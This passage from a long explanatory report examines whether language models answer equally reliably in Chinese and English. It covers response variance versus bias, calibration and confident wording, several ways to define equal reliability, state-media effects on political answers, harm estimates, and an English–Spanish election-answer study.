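The system also retrieves passages from a medical reference work, so its total gain overstates the benefit of using two languages. The fairest comparison is with GPT-4o reasoning step by step and using the same reference work. On Chinese medical questions, the two-language system scored 85.0% on one test and 71.9% on a harder one, while GPT-4o scored 82.9% and 69.1%. Gao and colleagues found that removing the local-language reasoning hurt performance only moderately in Chinese and more in languages with less training text.

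### What a user can infer

A Chinese speaker has little reason to translate an ordinary medical question into English before asking it. Reasoning in English raises scores by a few points on average, but many models reason in English anyway, and the user's own translation may lose a detail. Chinese is the better first choice for questions about Chinese law, insurance or herbal medicine.

The choice also depends on the model. On the common-sense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher. This difference is a reason not to apply one rule to every model, although these are not specialist questions and the scores don't show which language either model reasoned in.

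Someone who wants to use English should include the original Chinese question with the translation. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the model always had both versions. It also helps to give the standard name of a disease or drug in both scripts.

If the chatbot shows its reasoning, a user who reads English can check whether the opening lines restate the question correctly. If they get the disease, dose or time wrong, the user has good reason to distrust the answer, however well it reads in Chinese. A correct restatement rules out a misreading, but the model may still lack the fact or make a mistake later.

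## Unstable answers as a source of the gap

A model may understand a Chinese question and have learned the relevant fact, yet give the right answer only some of the time. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so asking the same question ten times might produce eight right answers and two wrong ones. Response variance is how much the answers differ between attempts. If it is higher in Chinese than in English, a model can score lower in Chinese even when its most common answer to each question is the same in both languages.

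Piratla, Jain and colleagues at Google (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* that most of the gap between languages arises this way, rather than from bias, where the favoured answer itself changes with the language. Their main example is the founding date of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation. The answer, 1992, comes from a Wikipedia page that exists only in Hindi. When the researchers collected a hundred answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash in other languages, they scattered around the right date, whereas guesses from a model that didn't recognise the name in those languages could have fallen almost anywhere in history.

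### The same favourite, held less firmly

In their account, a model gives each possible answer a score, and *z* is the list of these scores. It then draws its answer at random from the probabilities

softmax(α*z*)

The number α sets how much probability the model gives its top answer. A large α gives that answer nearly all the probability, and an α near zero makes all the answers about equally likely. If an error is unbiased, the scores are the same in the source and target languages, and only α is smaller in the target language. The top answer is then the same in both languages, whether or not it is correct.

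Let γ be the target language's α divided by the source language's, *p* the probability of the favourite in the source language, and *m* the number of possible answers. Piratla and colleagues' Proposition 3 gives a minimum for the favourite's probability in the target language:

target probability ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^γ)

For a question with four options and a γ of 0.5, if the model chooses its favourite answer 90% of the time in the source language, (0.10 ÷ 0.90)^0.5 is 0.33 and 3^0.5 is 1.73. Their product is 0.58, so the minimum probability of that answer in the other language is 1 ÷ 1.58, or 63%. If the source probability is 99%, the minimum is 85%. When the favourite is correct, accuracy on a single attempt could therefore fall by up to 27 points from 90%, or 14 points from 99%.

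A γ of 0.5 is a severe loss of firmness. With a γ of 0.9, a source probability of 90% can fall as low as 87%, so even slightly less firm answers could produce a gap of about three points, similar to the gaps *HealMed* found for recent proprietary models. The minimum is also much lower when there are many possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers and a γ of 0.5, a source probability of 99% can fall as low as 24%.

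Answer voting, asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, can recover much of the lost accuracy. In the 63% example, the most common of five answers would be right about 85% of the time, and the most common of ten about 96%. But voting lowers accuracy when the error is biased toward one wrong answer. If the model chose one wrong option 63% of the time and the right one 12%, the most common of ten answers would be right only about 1% of the time.

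### Ten answers to each question

Piratla and colleagues used this contrast to test their account. They reasoned that if combining answers brings the two languages closer together, the errors are mostly unbiased. They collected ten answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of questions. ECLeKTic has about 5,500 items in 12 languages, including Chinese, based on Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. The other set has about 2,000 questions from the academic test MMLU, with answer options in a mixture of five European languages. The researchers judged about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and 95% on the mixed-language MMLU to be unbiased.

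Both estimates are probably too high. For ECLeKTic, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists in each language and measured the distance between the averages. They counted a question as unbiased if this distance was smaller with ten answers than with one. But if *n* is the number of answers in each language, then on average:

squared distance = (distance between the true averages)² + (source variance + target variance) ÷ *n*

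The last term shrinks as *n* grows, even when the model favours different answers in the two languages. A smaller distance therefore shows that the answers varied, but it doesn't rule out bias. A more informative test is whether the distance falls as low as the distance between two correct answers, which the researchers also plotted.

The MMLU estimate is also lenient because, when the favourites differ, it subtracts only the difference in probability for the source language's favourite. If the favourites differed on a fifth of the questions and this difference averaged 25 points, the estimate would still be 95%.

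Questions that ask for a year, about 18% of ECLeKTic, give cleaner evidence because software can match the answers exactly. Accuracy in the target languages rose as the researchers combined more answers. With ten answers, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models they plotted. This suggests that variance causes a good part of the gap, though it doesn't establish that the gap had closed. Some of the remaining errors came from translation. In one Chinese question, the name of the Rock Basement festival had become "Rock Cellar".

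Piratla and colleagues also put five translations of the question into one prompt and took a single answer, which raised scores by up to 12 points. The table shows how often the models were right in both the source and target languages. The last two columns cover only questions from English pages asked in Chinese and questions from Chinese pages asked in English.

| Right in both languages | All languages, question alone | All languages, with translations | English and Chinese, question alone | English and Chinese, with translations |
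|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.0% | 32.5% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% | 35.7% | 27.3% | 27.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained 12 points across all languages but almost nothing between English and Chinese. Most of the English and Chinese scores are multiples of 1/77, which suggests that this subset has only about 77 questions. Differences of several points could therefore be due to chance.

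These gains are weak evidence about variance, because translations may also help a model recognise a name. DeepSeek-R1 gained slightly more, 12.5 points, when it only translated the question into English before answering. In another test, the researchers left names in the source language's script and put the rest of the question in the target language, which closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. Difficulty recognising names could lower a model's confidence in the right answer or lead it to a different one. Piratla and colleagues do not determine the cause of the higher variance.

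The questions also limit how far the results apply, because facts from a single Wikipedia page are far more obscure than most of what a licensing examination tests. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, asked 20 models each question ten times and found that losses between languages had nearly disappeared on translated tests of mathematics and academic knowledge but remained on ECLeKTic. For two OpenAI open-weight models, the fitted trend implies that if they always answered a question correctly in the source language, they would answer it correctly about 82% of the time in another. This is an average, so it could reflect unstable answers on many questions or consistently wrong answers on a few.

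### Temperature zero and voting

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely next token, but the resulting answer can differ from the average of its answers at a higher temperature. For the founding-date question, Piratla and colleagues got 1986 every time at temperature zero. At the default temperature, the answers averaged 1991.7, very close to the correct 1992, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years.

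The most likely next token does not always lead to the most likely final answer. Suppose a model can take three reasoning routes to a question whose correct answer is 1992. It takes one route 40% of the time and ends at 1986, and each of the other two 30% of the time and ends at 1992. At temperature zero it always follows the 40% route and answers 1986. With normal sampling, 60% of its answers are 1992, so a majority vote across samples would usually be right.

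A temperature of zero can therefore make a wrong answer look dependable. It doesn't guarantee identical answers either, because rounding errors and differences in how some models route text through their networks can change the result between runs.

### Evidence that the favoured answer changes

If random variation caused most differences between languages, removing it should make the languages agree more. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested this with agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They ran each task twice in every language and compared the actions. In four models, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to zero raised agreement within a language from 0.70 to 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised agreement between languages only from 0.60 to 0.61. Five-way voting raised agreement by about 0.05 between languages and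 by 0.07 to 0.08 within one.

This is good evidence that language changes what agents do, but weaker evidence that it changes their answers. The agents often began by translating the task into English, a step that an English task doesn't need, so they could take different actions and still reach the same answer.

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, did compare answers, taking ten samples at each of two temperatures from four models in six languages, not including Chinese. The spread of answers differed most between languages for people's occupations and home cities, and least for capitals. Manev attributes these differences to the language of the prompt. However, his measure also rises when a model favours the same answer less firmly, so it doesn't separate bias from variance. Some questions, such as the nationality of someone with two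 passports, also had several valid answers.

Failing to recall a fact can also change which answer a model favours. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found training runs in which English and Arabic knowledge stayed almost entirely separate.

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared Chinese and English directly, although it measured how models' ratings differ from people's, not factual accuracy. Results correlated at 0.98 between two halves of the repeated answers, but at only 0.56 between English and Chinese prompts. Random variation can't explain so large a drop. Rewording the prompt had a similar effect, lowering the correlation to an average of 0.53, so switching to Chinese may partly act like any other change of wording.

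### Repeated runs on specialist questions

Most of the paired studies of Chinese and English medical questions asked each question only once per language, so they can't distinguish unstable errors from biased ones. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* acknowledges that random variation could have affected its results.

Studies that repeat questions in Chinese alone find both errors that change between runs and errors that repeat. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* asked each model 237 questions twice. DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer both times on 206 questions. GPT-4o did so on 166 and changed its answer on the other 71, some of which voting might have improved. But GPT-4o repeated a wrong answer on 24 questions and DeepSeek V3 on 14, and voting would probably leave most of those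 wrong.

A newer model also gives unstable answers. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking in the medical laboratory professional title examination* measured agreement across three attempts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.75 to 0.81 on the four exam papers, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.72 to 0.84.

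*Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one example in both languages, a question about the volume of fluid used to flush a dose of adrenaline into a newborn's vein.

| Correct answers in three attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 3 |

DeepSeek-R1's English error looks biased, while ChatGPT-5 was unstable in Chinese. Xu and colleagues scored each question by a two-out-of-three vote, which marks both models wrong in their weaker language. But three attempts are too few to show which answer a model gives most often. A model that was right 60% of the time would still be marked wrong about 35% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that each model did better in its main training language, but a single question can't establish that.

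The study also reports very high agreement between attempts, but its scores contradict this. DeepSeek-R1 got 15, 18 and 16 of the 21 English quiz questions right, so at least three answers changed between right and wrong. That means kappa can be no higher than about 0.90, but the study reports 0.95.

Stable total scores don't rule out unstable answers. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 each got similar totals in repeated runs of a set of English and Polish cases. But unstable answers would lower the Polish total by a similar amount in each run, so to detect them researchers have to compare the answers to each question across runs.

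In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) asked five models 114 Swiss examination questions ten times each in professionally translated German, French and Italian versions. Average accuracy was significantly lower in Italian than in German. Scoring only each model's most common answer to each question would show how much of this gap comes from instability.

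No published study seems to have done this for a full set of paired Chinese and English medical questions. *Beyond accuracy* came close, putting 30 questions about care after childbirth to ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 three times in each language. But it had experts judge only the Chinese answers for correctness and used the English ones only to measure readability.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs may not help much, even where answers vary. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for only 62% of assessments, yet a majority vote had little effect on its performance.

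Users seldom ask a question ten times, so the score from a single attempt is closer to what they experience. Software could generate ten answers and choose one by vote, using roughly ten times as much computation. Someone who asks two or three times in new chats can at least discover that an answer is unstable. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are right, especially when the right answer depends on the country. If a model usually follows an American guideline when a doctor in Shanghai asks about treatment, voting will make it do so more consistently.

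## What equal reliability could mean

Equal reliability in Chinese and English could mean at least five different things, and a model can meet one of these standards while failing most of the others.

### Five standards

Equal accuracy requires the model to answer the same share of paired questions correctly in each language, so that the language gap is zero.

A stricter standard requires the Chinese and English answers to every paired question to mean the same thing. If both versions of each question have the same correct answer, a model that meets this standard is also equally accurate in the two languages, because each answer is either right in both or wrong in both. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee matching answers, since a model can get the same number of questions right in each language without getting the same questions right.

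Equal calibration requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy equally well in both languages, though the accuracies can differ. A model is perfectly calibrated in a language if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. A model that is right 95% of the time in English and 85% in Chinese could meet this standard by being less confident in Chinese, so users would know to check more of its Chinese answers.

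Equal reliability could mean that the model makes the same number of harmful errors per thousand questions in each language. Someone would first have to decide which errors are harmful. Telling a patient with G6PD deficiency to take nitrofurantoin would count, but getting the year of the drug's discovery wrong would not. Comparing the share of errors that are harmful would be misleading. If that share were a tenth in both languages but the model made errors twice as often in Chinese, Chinese speakers would get harmful answers twice as often.

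A common minimum is a level that a model must reach in every language, such as 90% accuracy and at most 10 harmful errors per thousand questions. A model that scored 97% in English and 91% in Chinese would meet the accuracy minimum, while one that scored 60% in both would fail despite being equally accurate in each. A developer could make accuracy equal by worsening the English answers, which would help nobody, and a common minimum gives no reason to do that. Its weakness is that it allows any gap between languages as long as they all meet it.

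These invented results show how the standards come apart:

| 1,000 paired questions | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 950 |
| Right in both languages | 915 | 915 |
| Right in this language only | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong in both languages | 15 | 15 |
| Harmful errors | 5 | 15 |
| Average confidence | 95% | 99% |

The model meets the equal-accuracy standard because it scores 95% in each language. It fails the same-answer standard because it gets 70 questions right in only one language. On the 15 questions it gets wrong in both, its wrong answers may or may not be the same, so its answers match on between 915 and 930 questions.

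The model also fails equal calibration when judged by average confidence, which equals its accuracy in English but exceeds its accuracy by four points in Chinese. The model could still be poorly calibrated in English, because overconfidence on some questions could cancel underconfidence on others in the average.

Harmful errors are three times as common in Chinese as in English, so the model fails that standard too. The counts are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact P value is between 0.002 and 0.04, depending on how many questions led to harmful errors in both languages.

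Whether the model meets a common minimum depends on what that minimum is. It passes in both languages if the only requirement is 90% accuracy, but it passes only in English if the limit is 10 harmful errors per thousand questions.

None of the five standards covers how easy an answer is to understand. In the study of consumer health questions, DeepSeek did worse on this in English.

### Agreement and directional consistency

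Researchers usually test the same-answer standard with an agreement score. *BenchMAX* (2025) uses plain agreement, the share of questions that a model gets right in both languages or wrong in both, so a model that got everything wrong in both languages would score 100%.

Ahmad and colleagues avoid this problem with directional consistency, which asks how many of the right answers in English are still right in the other language:

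directional consistency = right in both languages ÷ right in English

For the invented model, this is 915 ÷ 950, or 96.3%. *MultiLoKo* (2025) uses a similar measure that treats the two languages alike. It divides the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. The next table adds a second invented model that gets only 300 questions right in each language.

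| | First model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in each language | 950 | 300 |
| Right in both | 915 | 280 |
| Wrong in both | 15 | 680 |
| Plain agreement | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Directional consistency | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Right in both ÷ right in either | 92.9% | 87.5% |

Plain agreement ranks the weaker model higher because it counts the 680 questions that this model gets wrong in both languages as agreement. The other two measures rank the stronger model higher.

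Directional consistency can still be high mainly because accuracy is high. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, directional consistency would equal accuracy in the second language. The first invented model would then score 95%, so its 96.3% mostly reflects high accuracy. In Ahmad and colleagues' test of true-or-false claims, Mistral-7B's directional consistency averaged 71.5% across seven languages, only about seven points above its accuracy in those languages. Qwen-32B averaged 90.3%, 13 points above its accuracy.

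The measure also depends on which language's right answers are checked against the other. Before the consistency training by Liu, Qi and colleagues, about 77% of the academic questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in English were also answered correctly in Chinese, while 87% of those it answered correctly in Chinese were also answered correctly in English. After training, the first figure had risen by less than one percentage point and the second by almost five.

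Some researchers want to measure consistency separately from accuracy, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) does this by comparing methods within three groups of questions, based on whether the model answers correctly in both languages, one or neither. But if each question has a single correct answer, two right answers must agree and a right answer must disagree with a wrong one. Any real difference between methods must therefore come from the questions that the model gets wrong in both languages, where higher consistency means giving the same wrong answer more often.

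Shared mistakes may still interest developers. *MuBench* (2025) treats them as a sign that a model represents the languages similarly. On two of MuBench's harder tests, GPT-4o was less consistent across languages than two of Google's Gemma models but much more accurate, so a user would normally prefer it.

### Whether medical answers should match

The same-answer standard is also controversial in principle. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States who worked in medicine, language technology or anthropology. Respondents chose whether medical answers should follow current science whatever the language of the question, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture where people use that language.

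In Germany, 65% of medical professionals chose the first position, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German result differed significantly from an even split. Language technology researchers were also divided, with 61% choosing the first position. Anthropologists clearly preferred the second.

The survey does not establish what doctors want, because it ties language to culture. Neither position fits a doctor who wants the same answer in every language about how a drug works but wants screening advice to follow the patient's national guidelines. The survey did not cover China, and Bui and colleagues found no study of whether matching or adapted answers lead to better outcomes for users.

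Some answers legitimately differ between countries, so a fairer version of the standard would keep the user's country fixed and change only the language. A patient in Toronto should then get the same advice in Chinese as in English.

### Calibration in Chinese and English

The best direct evidence on calibration comes from small open-weight models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, gave models 1,000 questions per language from MMMLU and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

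calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group.

| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 41.9 | 61.2% | 23.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 33.6 | 54.0% | 16.7% |
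| Phi-4 | 20.5 | 32.0 | 73.1% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 9.1 | 16.1 | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 12.5 | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7 | 17.1 | 57.4% | 52.2% |

Four models have a larger calibration error in Chinese than in English, but the two largest Chinese errors are doubtful. Llama's can't be right if the study's other figures are correct. A calibration error cannot exceed the average distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as zero. For Llama in Chinese, that distance is about 36 points, based on the study's averages, which is smaller than the reported error.

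Llama and Mistral also scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they probably often failed to answer in the expected format. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a score of 42% for the same Llama model on similar questions in Chinese. Without Llama and Mistral, two models are better calibrated in English and two in Chinese.

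The calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Aya was overconfident in both languages, while Llama was mostly underconfident outside English. Users are more likely to trust wrong answers if a model is overconfident and to doubt right ones if it is underconfident.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found a clearer advantage for English. It tested 23 open-weight models on 1,000 questions in seven languages. On average, calibration was significantly better in English than in Chinese. Language was still related to calibration after the researchers accounted for accuracy, so more wrong answers outside English did not fully explain the difference.

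The models' calibration also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options were the best calibrated, and the percentages they stated when asked were the worst. Someone who asks a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage may therefore be using one of its least reliable signals. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading proprietary models.

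Developers can sometimes improve calibration without changing a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside English, the probabilities in a model's late middle layers often matched its accuracy better than those in its last layer. By choosing a set of layers for each language, they cut Llama's average calibration error across 15 languages from 22.4 to 6.0 points. Choosing the layers requires questions with known answers in each language.

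### Confident wording and readers' reliance

Most users see words such as "definitely" or "I think" rather than probabilities. Rathi and colleagues tested how well this wording matched accuracy by asking GPT-4o 7,494 academic questions in each of five languages. They asked each question three times, with examples that showed the model how to express certainty or doubt. Crowdworkers who reported advanced proficiency in the relevant language then rated how confident the model's phrases sounded.

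GPT-4o used strongly confident wording in about 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. In Mandarin, 18% of these confident answers were wrong, compared with 11% in English. These figures imply about 144 confidently worded wrong answers per thousand answers in Mandarin and 47 in English. Accuracy differed much less, at 75.8% in Mandarin and 81.0% in English. Most of the threefold difference therefore comes from how often the model used confident wording.

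The comparison has several weaknesses. Google Translate produced the Mandarin questions, which may have lowered accuracy. The Mandarin answers date from February 2025 and the English ones from September 2024. The Mandarin raters also disagreed with each other more than the English raters did, mainly over whether wording was moderately or strongly confident. The 80% is therefore less certain than the 42%.

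Confident wording does harm only if readers rely on the answer. To measure this reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. They saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly confident answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging that models use in Japanese may protect readers less than it seems.

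The researchers estimated the chance that a reader relies on a confidently worded answer that is wrong by multiplying the reliance rate by the share of confident answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They did not test Mandarin readers, because the models produced too few hedged answers in Mandarin for the experiment. If Mandarin readers relied on confident wording only as often as the French group, the risk would be about 10%, and at the Japanese rate it would be about 14%. Both are higher than the English figure, but they remain illustrative until someone measures Mandarin readers' behaviour.

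The experiment may also understate how much people rely on ordinary answers. Models seldom express confidence or doubt unless asked, and earlier work found that readers rely on plain answers even more than on confident ones. But a patient might check advice about a drug more carefully than an answer to a geography quiz.

Terranova and colleagues studied how readers of several languages, including Chinese, interpret confident and hedged wording. Eight Chinese and ten English speakers each read 80 answers in their own language and gave a range for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was correct. The average range was 41% to 66% in Chinese and 39% to 61% in English. The researchers report significant differences between several languages, but none between Chinese and English. This suggests that readers of the two languages interpret such wording similarly, although the groups were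 small and GPT-5 mini had written the phrases. The researchers didn't test whether readers would act on the answers.

### Hallucination and harmful errors

There is less evidence on hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported as fact. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) found that six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, hallucinated less in Mandarin than in Hindi or Farsi. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found lower hallucination rates in English and German than in Danish and Icelandic. Both results fit the idea that models hallucinate less in languages with more training text. But the studies used different models, texts and measures, so combining their results does not measure any gap between Chinese and English.

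The closest direct comparison is still Jin and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model that contradicted experts far more often in Chinese than in English. A current comparison would need the same questions in both languages and graders who are equally accurate in each.

Even then, a hallucination rate would not measure how harmful the errors are. An invented journal reference and an invented drug dose each count as one hallucination, but the dose is far more dangerous. To compare harm between the two languages, doctors would have to grade how serious each error was without knowing which language it came from.

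The direction of errors matters too. Xu and Hu (2026), as described by Bui and colleagues, found that on mental health tasks, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers and rated depression as less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English. If a model underestimated depression in Chinese as often as it overestimated it in English, its accuracy could be the same in both languages, but Chinese speakers would be more likely to miss out on treatment.

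### A difference that favours one side

The clearest evidence that a model's answers can shift in one direction between Chinese and English comes from politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared commercial models' answers to Chinese and English prompts about China's leaders and institutions. Nine people rated pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, and they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Random differences would give a figure of about 50%.

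The researchers attribute at least part of this shift to the training text. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that overlapped with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, but as many as 24% of those mentioning political leaders or institutions.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text could change a model's answers by training Llama 2 further on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. State-scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). This is good evidence that state media can cause such a shift, but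 weaker evidence of how much it contributes to the shift in commercial models, because their developers don't disclose the training text and may also train the models to handle political questions differently in each language.

Messing, a co-author of the paper, writes that the team tested the commercial models in 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, newer models completed distinctive state-media phrases more often than the older ones. This result suggests that the newer models have memorised more of this text, but it doesn't measure how favourable their answers are.

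An agreement score could show that the Chinese and English answers differed, but not that most differences favoured the same side. Country-specific answers can't explain the pattern, because both versions asked about the same institutions. The ratings don't show which answer was more accurate. The Chinese answer could be too favourable, the English one too critical, or both.

Because the questions were political, the 75.3% can't be used to estimate bias in medical or other technical answers. State media has an obvious reason to praise political leaders but usually none to change the recommended dose of an antibiotic. Questions about how well the government handled an epidemic are closer to the study's, and researchers would need to test them separately.

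## Whether uneven reliability is a safety problem

A chatbot that writes stiff Chinese is a worse product, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. One that misses a dangerous drug combination more often when the question is in Chinese could. The argument for treating uneven reliability as a matter of safety, and not only of quality, has four premises:

1. People act on chatbots' answers to specialist questions.
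2. With some models, the risk of a wrong answer depends on the language of the question.
3. Users can't see this difference.
4. Developers can measure it, and can then reduce it or tell users about it.

The conclusion also depends on how safety is defined. In everyday use, a product is unsafe if it exposes people to a risk of serious harm that they can't reasonably foresee and that the maker could have removed or warned them about. The conclusion follows from the premises under that definition wherever the errors are serious enough. Some people reserve "AI safety" for deliberate misuse or for systems that escape human control, and they would call this problem something else, but the name doesn't change the risk to the patient.

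### How people use the answers

The best evidence on use comes from the United States and concerns health. In a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, 32% of adults said they had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) gives a lower figure of one in four, or more than 66 million people.

Some people use AI to help make medical decisions as well as to look things up. In the KFF poll, 16% of all adults had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care, and 19% had used it to understand or compare treatments. Among those who had asked AI about their physical health, 69% trusted AI tools at least a fair amount to give reliable health information.

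A doctor can catch some of the mistakes. KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. The rest, about one in eight adults, did not. Many of them probably had minor questions, but if a chatbot wrongly describes a symptom as harmless, the user may stay home because of that answer, and no doctor will see the error.

KFF interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its figures are weak evidence about people who ask in Chinese. The cost and availability of care drive some of the American use and are different in mainland China, so habits there may differ. The poll also didn't cover legal advice. A wrong answer about a visa or the deadline for an appeal can do lasting damage, and fewer people have a lawyer who might correct it. The first premise is well supported for health questions in the United States, and plausible but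 largely unmeasured for Chinese speakers and for legal questions.

### A small gap over many questions

The measured gaps between Chinese and English are often only a few points, and some favour Chinese. A gap that favours Chinese is still a problem, because it puts the extra risk on people who ask in English, such as a foreign doctor in Shanghai. If a model has no gap in a subject, the second premise is false and the argument doesn't apply to that model in that subject.

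Whether a small gap matters depends on how many people rely on the answers. Suppose people ask a million consequential questions in Chinese, and the model makes one more error per hundred answers than it would in English. Suppose also that people act on 30% of the wrong answers, and that 5% of those actions cause harm. All these figures are invented. Then:

extra cases of harm = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 150

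The number of extra cases of harm depends heavily on the share of wrong answers that people act on and the share of those actions that cause harm. If these shares were 10% and 1%, there would be 10 extra cases. If they were 50% and 10%, there would be 500. Examination scores don't measure either share.

The next table compares the extra harm with the harm that would happen anyway, assuming that 5% of the English answers and 6% of the Chinese ones are wrong. The last column shows the case where people act on Chinese answers more readily than on English ones.

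| Per million questions (invented) | English | Chinese | Chinese, with more reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Share acted on | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong answers acted on | 15,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Cases of harm (5% of those) | 750 | 900 | 1,200 |

In the middle column, 750 of the 900 cases would also have happened at the English error rate, so closing the gap would prevent the other 150. Lowering the error rate by one point in both languages would prevent 300 across the two million questions, so a developer might do more good by improving the model generally. This seriously limits the argument when the gap is small.

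In the last column, by contrast, Chinese speakers suffer 450 more cases of harm than English speakers, three times the earlier difference, although the model is no less accurate than before. Such a difference in reliance is possible, since GPT-4o's wording was more confident in Mandarin in the test by Rathi and colleagues, but nobody has measured it.

### Election answers in English and Spanish

A study of American election rules found a much larger gap than most of the Chinese medical tests did, on questions that ordinary people might act on. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 typical voter questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. Both versions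 of each question were about the same state's rules, so differences between countries can't explain the gap.

| 900 answers in each language | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Most of the gap came from answers that got the main point right but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot for someone without the required identification. On the basic question of whether a person can vote by mail, 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

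All six models did worse in Spanish than in English, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. A Spanish speaker using GPT-5.5 was more likely to get a complete answer than an English speaker using Muse Spark, Grok, DeepSeek or Claude Sonnet.

The gap almost disappeared when the question contained a false or disputed claim, as in a leading question about fraud in postal voting. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that news coverage and fact-checks of well-known claims help the models refute them. A developer who tested only resistance to misinformation would have concluded that the two languages were about equally safe.

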